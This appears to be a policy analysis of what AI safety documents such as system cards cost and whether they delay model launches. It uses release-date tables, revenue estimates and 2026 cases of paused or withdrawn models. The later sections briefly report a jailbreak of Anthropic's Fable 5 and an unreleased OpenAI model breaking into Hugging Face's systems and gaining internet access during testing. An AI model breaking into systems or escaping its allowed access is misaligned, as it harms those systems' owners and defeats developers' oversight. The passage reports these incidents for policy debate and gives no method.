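| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | None | None |

Length is a poor measure of openness to outsiders, since OpenAI gave more space to outside tests than Anthropic did, in a card about a quarter as long. The table also leaves out some related documents, such as Anthropic's separate 25-page report on Claude 4's safeguards.

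Anthropic's cards have grown since then. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that the median card for popular models on Hugging Face was about 450 to 480 words. If a page holds 300 words, Anthropic's card was about 200 times as long.

Any estimate of what such a card costs rests on assumptions. If staff spent ten hours on each page, including internal review, at $250 an hour, 319 pages would cost about $800,000. Frontier developers may pay their specialists twice that rate, which would bring the total to about $1.6 million. The cost could be lower because much of each card repeats earlier ones. The commentary on Fable 5 skips sections that had hardly changed, and thezvi found no meaningful differences in the training summary for Mythos 5.2. AI tools can presumably also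 draft some of the text.

Anthropic also has to produce these documents often. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and cards followed for Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. At $800,000 each, the four cards would cost $3.2 million, or about 0.02% of the company's revenue in one quarter.

Developers may find it harder to staff the documentation work than to fund it. The researcher who designed a biology test is often the best person to describe its results, but may also be needed to test the next model within a month. New hires help only if they know enough about the tests, and training them takes more of the same researchers' time.

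Anthropic seems willing to publish before everything is perfect. Two days after it issued the Fable 5 card, it corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name, fixed a description of one result and standardised the spelling. The corrections took some work but couldn't have delayed the launch, which had already happened.

### What a late launch would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and more than 80% of it came from model versions released in the previous six months. At 80%, that is about $1.03 billion a week over the 13-week quarter. This is a rough upper bound on the sales Anthropic would lose directly if a launch slipped by a week, because it assumes customers would spend nothing on the company's older models while they waited.

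In practice they would keep using the earlier model, and the company would lose only what the new one would have added:

lost revenue = weeks late × weekly revenue from recent models × share added by the new model

If the new model raises that revenue by 10%, delaying it by a week costs about $0.1 billion. The true percentage isn't public, so the table shows how the cost changes with it.

| Revenue added by the new model | Lost per day | Lost per week |
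|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3 million | $21 million |
| 10% | $15 million | $103 million |
| 30% | $44 million | $310 million |

A low percentage is plausible for some launches. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the earlier Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks. Fable 5.2 is also considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, so a short delay could even have raised revenue for a few days if some customers would have bought Fable 5.1 at its higher price. A model that does something entirely new would probably bring in more revenue.

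Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because the company saves the cost of running the new model during the delay. But competition could increase the loss. If a rival launched that week and 1% of Anthropic's sales moved to it for a whole quarter, Anthropic would lose a further $168 million, which is more than the direct loss from the delay at 10%.

Even so, a short delay can cost more than the document that causes it. At 10%, a delay of about 80 minutes would lose as much revenue as the assumed $800,000 cost of a 319-page card. Three extra days of redaction and legal review would lose about $44 million, over 50 times the card's cost. At 2%, the three-day loss would still be $9 million.

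These losses arise only if the document is the last task to finish. If it finishes three days after everything else, it could cost tens of millions of dollars. Otherwise, publication costs perhaps a million. Estimates based on staff hours don't capture this difference. A developer worried about cost would therefore do better to start writing early or hire more reviewers than to cut the document's budget.

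The EU Code's allowance of 15 business days for late reports could therefore be worth far more than the paperwork costs. If a company of Anthropic's size would otherwise have delayed its model by those three weeks, the allowance would save it about $0.3 billion in revenue at 10%.

### The argument about small developers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that disclosure rules do the most harm to startups. Perault makes the firm's case in *AI Model Facts*. A large company has lawyers, policy staff and money for outside advisers, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. Because the law can punish mistakes in a disclosure, the startup has to pay for careful checking, and its few engineers must stop building the product to help. Different state laws multiply the work. Perault expects the market to become more concentrated, since only large companies can absorb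 these costs.

The firm invests in startups and gives no cost figures, but the basic arithmetic is right. A $1.4 million compliance bill would equal 28% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 million, 0.28% for one that earns $500 million, and about 0.002% for Anthropic at its current rate of sales. The Future Society's estimates show the same pattern, even though the think tank was arguing for regulation. The cost as a share of investment is almost 20 times higher for the smaller model.

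The current laws exempt small companies, which answers most of this objection. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law covers only a handful of companies. New York also settled on a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The EU Code's safety and security chapter has a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide exceed it.

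*SB 53 FAQs* adds that an early-stage startup could not afford a training run large enough to fall under California's law. A well-funded newcomer with little revenue could still cross the computing threshold and would then have to publish the basic report. After spending tens of millions of dollars on training, though, it could afford to produce a page listing the model's languages and intended uses.

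Perault's complaint about conflicting state laws is stronger, although it now applies mainly to large companies. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company operating in both states needs a procedure that meets the shorter deadline, and more states could add their own rules.

Brookings notes the concern that companies might avoid the thresholds by keeping a training run just below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. A computing threshold also covers more companies as chips become cheaper, unless lawmakers raise the threshold. The revenue threshold protects small developers better, because a startup doesn't exceed it merely by training a larger model.

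Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet for every new base model, with details such as its training data cutoff date, the languages it supports and its scores on standard tests. Almost any developer could afford that, but it would omit the tests for dangerous capabilities that take up much of a system card, so it would be a poor substitute for the largest developers' reports. It would also be a new requirement for startups below the thresholds, which these state laws don't currently require to publish anything.

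## When safety documents appeared relative to product launches

The release dates of a model and its system card are usually public, and the gap between them is the most direct public evidence on whether cards delay launches. If the card came out long after the model, the developer launched without waiting for it. When both came out on the same day, the dates don't show whether the card was ready early or the developer delayed the launch to finish it.

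Of the 17 launches in the table, ten had a card by launch day, five got one between 6 and 49 days later, and two had none at launch. The table includes only launches with reasonably firm dates, so it omits Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and the 2026 flagships of Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

| Model | Public release | System card | Document lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | None at launch | No card |
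| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | With the launch | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
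| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | With the launch | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.20 (beta) | 17 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
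| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Earlier, for a limited preview | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0, possibly up to 5 days |

### When the product came first in 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan on 2 February 2025. It published the tool's system card on 25 February, the same day it opened the tool to cheaper plans. The card therefore came 23 days after the first release, or with no lag if the wider release counts as the launch.

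Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is more informative because it comes unusually close to separating the time needed for publishing from the time needed for testing. Google launched the model in late March with the label "experimental". According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was coming. A week later there was still no card. If the tests were complete at launch, as Google said, only the public document was missing. Had Google waited for the card, and staff worked at the same pace, it would have launched the model 22 days later. That is best read as an upper limit, because staff would presumably have worked faster if the launch had depended on the card.

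In July 2023, Google had signed a White House pledge to publish such reports for every major public release more powerful than the best existing model. It made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul, and none of these commitments carried penalties.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. That may have been consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. It also shows that a developer can avoid publishing a system card by deciding that a model is not a frontier model.

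xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported eight days after the launch. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results. The card to which the Future of Life Institute links has 20 August 2025 in its web address, which makes the lag 42 days.

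DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 with a 22-page technical report. The report had no content on safety evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). DeepSeek still had no published safety framework in July 2026, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so its quick releases can't be compared with those of a company that produces full documentation.

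xAI's lags probably had more to do with the priority it gave the cards than with the work involved. Its card for Grok 4.20 is eight pages, including references, and came 49 days after the beta. At ten staff hours a page, the rate assumed earlier for Anthropic's cards, eight pages would take one person two weeks. Anthropic published 319 pages on the day it launched Fable 5, although it also had more practice at producing cards.

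### Whether xAI's 2026 models had cards at launch

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, now operates as SpaceXAI. Of its three 2026 models in the table, only Grok 4.6 appears to have had a model card on launch day.

Grok 4.20 came out in beta on 17 February, according to the news article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, seven weeks later, and in it xAI wrote that the model was already available to the public through its web and mobile apps. The lag would be shorter if xAI counted a later date as the full release, but customers were using the model without the document in the meantime.

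The evidence is firmer for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI launched the model on 8 July, as CNA reported that day in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, but the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, had noted that the model launched without a card. California's law already required a report at launch, but that report need not be the card, so the six-day gap doesn't prove a breach.

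European customers waited six days longer than Americans for Grok 4.5, possibly because of paperwork. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the date the model entered the EU market, the same date as the card. xAI had last updated the training summary on 8 July, so that document did not cause the delay. The cause could have been the card, the confidential report that the EU Code of Practice requires, or something unrelated to documents. The confidential report is a more likely cause than the public card, since the Code requires signatories to publish a summary only in some cases.

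Reports conflict on whether Grok 4.6 had a model card when it launched on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has that date on its cover, but Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) complained a day later that the model had shipped without one. Forkast may have missed the card, or the company may have posted it after the cover date. The card must have existed by 17 August, when the company issued a revision with a list of corrections. It therefore appeared at most five days after the launch, and probably on the same day.

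The lag between a release and its safety documentation can depend on what counts as the release. xAI published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November, the day it announced the model. But it had been quietly running early versions on real users' requests since 1 November, according to The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast*. The lag was 16 days rather than zero if counted from that earlier date.

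### How often developers release

If publishing safety documents on launch day slowed developers substantially, those that do it might release models less often. The table shows the gaps between releases in 2026 for the three developers with enough reliable dates. For GPT-6 Astra and several of Anthropic's models, it uses the date of the safety document or summary page as the release date.

| Developer | Releases counted | Days between releases |
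|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (2 October), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 21, 24, 39, 21, 10, 38 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 77, 56 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 beta (17 February), Grok 4.5 (8 July), Grok 4.6 (12 August) | 141, 35 |

The Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 dates come from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), and the Sonnet 5.5 date comes from an Anthropic summary page (2026). The date of OpenAI's safety overview of Astra comes from ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' web pages.

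Anthropic publishes the longest model cards but averaged about 26 days between releases, compared with 67 for OpenAI and 88 for xAI. This suggests that publishing long cards doesn't greatly slow releases, although the companies differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

A comparison within one company is somewhat more informative. Between 24 February and 24 November 2025, Anthropic released seven models on six dates, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, with an average of 55 days between dates. Since then, its system cards have grown from about 120 pages to more than 300, while the average gap between release dates has roughly halved. Longer cards did not stop Anthropic from speeding up, but AI tools were also making its research faster over the same period, which could have hidden a delay caused by the cards.

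A small delay would be almost impossible to detect this way. Suppose every card had delayed Anthropic's launch by three days, and each delay had also pushed back the next model. Without the cards, the average gap between releases would have been 22.5 days instead of 25.5. Over the 153 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have gained less than one release.

The ranking of developers also depends on what counts as a flagship. Leaving out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models raises its average gap from 26 days to 38. Counting only the Fable models raises it to 77 days, which is longer than OpenAI's. Each choice is defensible, since Sonnet models are cheaper and less capable but customers still buy them as new products.

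Product names also make releases harder to count. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a single underlying model, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, so they could count as one release or two. OpenAI sells several versions of each generation and revises them between major launches. Its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, and it issued a separate document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for changes to the previous generation. Counting all of these would bring OpenAI's pace much closer to Anthropic's.

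Limited previews create a similar problem because the launch can be dated from either the preview or the general release. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a restricted group and published a card, which it promised to update for the general release. The US government's security concerns then delayed that release until 9 July. Dating the launch from the general release rather than the preview makes OpenAI look slower and its documentation look earlier relative to the launch.

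xAI had not widely released another flagship by 6 December, 116 days after Grok 4.6. Elon Musk had described a limited rollout of Grok 4.8 in mid-November with one or two weeks of refinement to follow, a window that had passed by the time Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, reported rumours of a launch on 9 December. Musk's explanations were all technical. The company was cleaning training data and had rewritten much of its software in C and C++. Nothing suggests that it was waiting for a card, so this long gap shouldn't count as a cost of documentation.

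### Delays that leave no public record

Grok 4.8 is unusual because Musk discusses his schedules in public. Most developers announce a model on the day they release it, so they can move the date without outsiders noticing.

A document lag of zero doesn't show whether publication delayed a launch. Suppose one developer has a model ready on Monday but waits until Thursday for its lawyers to approve the system card, while another has its card ready on Monday but needs until Thursday to set up servers. Both have a lag of zero, although publication delayed only the first. Any of the ten launches in the table that had a card by launch day could fit either description.

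The late cards show only that some developers were unwilling to delay a launch until the card was published, and those developers may have had the most to lose from a delay. The 2025 record can't show how long OpenAI or Google would have held back a product if they had felt bound to publish first.

Internal release schedules could settle the question, and even a few would be more informative than many public release dates. A developer's records would probably show when engineers stopped changing the model, when each team approved the launch and which task finished last. An outside auditor with access to those records could calculate the delay for each model without publishing anything commercially sensitive.

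### Shorter testing and punctual cards

A safety document can appear on time because the developer did less testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough and short of resources. They said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors, including Google, Meta and xAI.

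The report included two more specific criticisms. OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions that it continued to develop before release. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

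The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline. GPT-4 was a new kind of product in early 2023, and testers had to invent many of their methods. By 2025 they could reuse those methods, and some tests ran automatically. But automation doesn't give an outside specialist more time to explore a new model, and o3 was more capable than GPT-4, so testers had more to look for.

OpenAI published o3's card on launch day and Deep Research's card 23 days after launch. Neither lag measures how carefully the company tested the product, although o3 looks better documented in the table, because a developer can reduce its lag to zero by testing less.

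Information about testing times since then is incomplete. Outside testers described shorter testing windows to Axios in 2026, which suggests that o3 was not an isolated case. Developers have made some progress in testing the checkpoints they release. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final rounds of biological safety tests on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, xAI again reported most results on the final version but gave outside evaluators an early version.

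SpaceXAI said it had expanded its testing for Grok 4.6 before and after launch, including third-party tests, according to The Indian Express's *SpaceXAI unveils Grok 4.6, claims frontier-level performance at lower cost* (2026). More tests don't necessarily take more time, since a company can run them in parallel. It would help if every model card gave the number of days that internal and outside testers had with the model, which would take one line and reveal almost nothing to competitors.

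### Greenblatt's argument about deadlines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that tying safety documents to launches tends to make the documents worse. AI companies are in a hurry to release models, and launches are already complicated. If a document can block a launch, managers will press staff hard to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may also waste effort because they have to drop other work and do everything in a short period.

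On this view, requiring a safety document on launch day mainly hurts the quality of the document and strains the people who write it, but barely delays the launch. Studies of release dates would then show little or no delay from publication, even if the requirement did considerable harm to safety research.

The table is consistent with the first part of the argument. When no law required a card at launch, OpenAI, Google and xAI all released products without waiting for one. No public card is known to have caused a worldwide delay in any of the 17 launches, and the EU release of Grok 4.5 is at most a possible regional delay. Developers evidently treat launch dates as hard to move, although the record could be missing delays that were never disclosed.

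The evidence on quality is more mixed. Both Anthropic and SpaceXAI corrected launch-day cards within a week. Anthropic's changes to the Fable 5 card were mostly to labels and wording. SpaceXAI's changes were more serious. Five days after launch, its Grok 4.6 card showed corrected results for four evaluations, including tests of hacking, self-harm and honesty. Customers who chose a model before the correction may have relied on wrong numbers. We would expect errors like these if Greenblatt's argument is right.

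But not every quick revision is a correction. A day after publishing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI extended it to describe safeguards for the version it offered to software developers, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI seems to have been adding information as it widened access.

Late cards also contain mistakes. The Grok 4.20 card, published seven weeks after the beta, cites the wrong table for its honesty results. The Grok 4.5 card, six days late, skips a number in its list of coding tests. These slips are trivial, but they suggest that xAI did not use the extra time to check the cards carefully. Greenblatt could fairly answer that these cards had no firm deadline, so they are weak evidence about what developers would do under an enforced one-month deadline.

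In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, the most punctual publisher of safety documents, the highest grade for information sharing, a B+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, and xAI got a D. The grades show that a company that cares about its safety document can produce a fairly good one by a launch deadline. They don't refute Greenblatt, who is concerned with how good a given company's document would be if it had more time.

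There is stronger evidence that launch dates hold than that deadlines seriously damage the documents. Researchers could test the second claim by comparing the original and revised versions of many cards and counting only the corrections that changed a safety result, since one wrong result for a biological weapons test matters more than thirty spelling mistakes.

### Reporting on a separate schedule

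Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter or, as a second choice, within a set period after each release, such as a month. Either schedule would give writers time to decide what to disclose, and staff would not have to finish the document during the busiest days of a launch. A longer delay would also reduce the risk of revealing something about an upcoming product.

Greenblatt thinks most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally, often well before release. A reporting rule triggered by public release could miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally, or even encourage the company not to release it. Greenblatt therefore suggests that companies also report on internal models that are much more capable than their public ones.

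Of the five late cards in the table, those for Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.5 would have met a 30-day limit, while those for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 would have exceeded it. Most of the other developers in the table already publish on launch day, so the limit would be looser than their current practice, and some might publish the same document 30 days later.

Quarterly reporting delays safety information longer, which matters more now that models are replaced so quickly. Anthropic's Opus 5 card is dated 24 July 2026. A quarterly report at the end of September would have appeared 68 days later, eight days after Opus 5.5 was released. Many customers would have switched to a newer model before learning about Opus 5's weaknesses.

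Greenblatt accepts that periodic reports may come after a model has created a risk. The proposal relies on evidence about one model also applying to the next. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and each company's safeguards could handle the models it might train over the following months, ideally six. If progress became much faster, Greenblatt would want more frequent reports. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, which is a good reason to think a quarterly schedule may already be too slow for that company.

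The opposite approach would be to require an assessment before staff start using a model. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model broadly to staff, which would catch dangers earlier. Greenblatt is wary of making internal deployment the deadline for public reporting for now, because it would make the rush worse and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. Assessing the risks internally and publishing a report later would avoid most of that conflict.

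Some developers already separate part of their documentation from launches. In 2025 Google planned to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, alongside shorter model cards, according to the Future of Life Institute. California's law requires a report at launch and also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Outside researchers can't see those summaries.

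Anthropic's risk reports are closer to Greenblatt's proposal because the company publishes them. Even with the February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic still faces pressure at launch because it publishes a system card with each major model. It released at least four more models between the August report and mid-November.

Publishing safety reports on a separate schedule from product launches doesn't guarantee a better argument either. No launch depended on the February report, but METR still found the report's reasoning about automated research inadequate. Outside review probably did more to expose that weakness than the separate schedule did.

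A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish on launch day what users and regulators need immediately: the dangerous capabilities found, the safeguards added and the reasons for releasing the model. They could then take another 30 days to publish detailed methods and less urgent results. The launch-day document might then be short enough to check properly, and researchers would not have to wait a quarter for the rest.

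## Delayed and withdrawn models, and what held them back

Developers rarely explain why a launch slipped. In six cases between July 2025 and October 2026, developers gave a public reason for holding a model back, and none cited the work of writing or publishing a safety document. Companies have some choice in which reason they give, and saying a model needs more safety tests sounds better than admitting it is weak. The stated reason is most reliable for the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because US officials confirmed the order that led to it.

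| Case | Dates | Length | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Mid-July to 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Product launch | More safety tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April to 9 June 2026 | About 2 months | General release, while selected partners had access | Hacking ability and missing safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | Products already in use | Government order |
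| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days | General release, while about 20 companies had access | Government request |
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced 18 August 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Training, and possibly one launch | Security incident and test results |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Training and evaluation | Security incident |

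### Extra tests and missing safeguards

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in the week of 14 July 2025. Days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it indefinitely, saying the team needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was out. The company released it on 5 August, about three weeks late.

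OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Phillips notes in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that Altman had announced a similar delay a month earlier and that the company was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models. But Clark's point is a good reason for extra testing, since a developer can repair or switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies others have downloaded. If testing did take the three weeks, it would have taken just as long if OpenAI had kept the results private.

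Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release, saying that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made it too dangerous. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their products before attackers found the flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block many hacking requests.

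Safeguards were probably the main bottleneck. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Managers seldom do that when work is well on schedule. Some of the two months may also have gone into improving the model.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to the more cynical view that Anthropic's warnings are a form of marketing. If so, the restricted release was partly publicity, and the two months were not purely a loss. But Anthropic accepted burdens that a publicity campaign would not need. It set Fable 5's filters so broadly that they blocked many harmless requests, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said had real drawbacks.

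### Models the US government held back

Fable 5 was on sale for less than four days before Anthropic had to withdraw it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards through prompting. The next afternoon officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners, but Anthropic did not meet the deadline.

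The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that evening, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes as one of a series of reversals. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. If Fable 5 added 10% to revenue from recent models, those days would have cost Anthropic about $0.28 billion at its third-quarter sales rate. The loss was probably smaller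 if June sales were below that rate.

A government order caused this withdrawal. Officials said they were concerned about a gap in the safeguards, but they and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding work. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. This early access could lengthen later launches, even though officials would see the results in private.

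Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the model to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June and released the model generally 13 days later. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the preview at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company described the arrangement as voluntary. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes OpenAI objecting to such government approval becoming "the long-term default".

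Neither the safeguards nor the safety documentation seems to have caused the 13-day delay. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the model's defences, according to the launch post reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. It had also published a system card with the preview, before most customers could use the model.

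### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on unreleased models several times in 2026. In July, it said it had cut off staff access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, because limited internal use had exposed kinds of failure its tests had missed. The company then used those failures to design new tests, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

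The August pause was larger. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and OpenAI had found early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both as reasons for slowing down.

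It is unclear whether customers had to wait longer for anything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. TechSpot wrote that OpenAI had decided to slow the release of Astra, but OpenAI's statement mentions delays to frontier research, not a postponed launch. GPT-6 Astra came out around 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Without the original schedule, outsiders cannot tell how much sooner it might have appeared.

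OpenAI said that the new precautions were expensive. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI would have had to pay for all of this even if it had never announced the pause.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a second pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause may have delayed a later product, but probably by less than 11 days if staff could use the time for other work. In both cases OpenAI published its account after it had stopped the work, so the account can't have caused the pause.

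### Did public warnings provoke the export controls?

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is still the most plausible example of publication seriously disrupting a release. Anthropic had said publicly that its models were unusually good at hacking, and the government then forced it to take them offline. If the public evidence led to the order, some of the 19 days offline should be attributed to publishing it.

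The timing is consistent with Anthropic's own warnings having given the US government a justification for acting. In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's latest model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, finance and national security. Anthropic also wrote in a paper that month that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* sets out this sequence, but it describes the paper as a call for a temporary halt, which overstates the passage it quotes.

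Supporters of the order also used Anthropic's position against the company. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks argued that it was hard to call a jailbreak of such a weapon anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

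Several critics of Anthropic drew the same connection. The AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that Amodei's "fear mongering" had finally paid off. According to Ingram's *The Anthropic AI danger chickens come home to roost*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, thought the order was bad policy but said Anthropic had largely brought it on itself by exaggerating the risk of catastrophe and repeatedly calling for export controls. EFF, a digital rights group, called the government's treatment of Anthropic unconstitutional retaliation, but also thought the company had fed public anxiety about its models.

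These reactions are good evidence that Anthropic's warnings made the order easier to defend, but much weaker evidence that officials would have left Fable 5 alone without the warnings.

Officials had much private information about the model. Anthropic had worked with national security agencies on the release of Mythos Preview, and the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times without hearing an objection. The immediate trigger was also private. Amazon's researchers had tested a product that anyone could use, and at least five other companies called officials with concerns. Even without a published system card, Amazon could have found the same jailbreak and Jassy could have made the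 same call.

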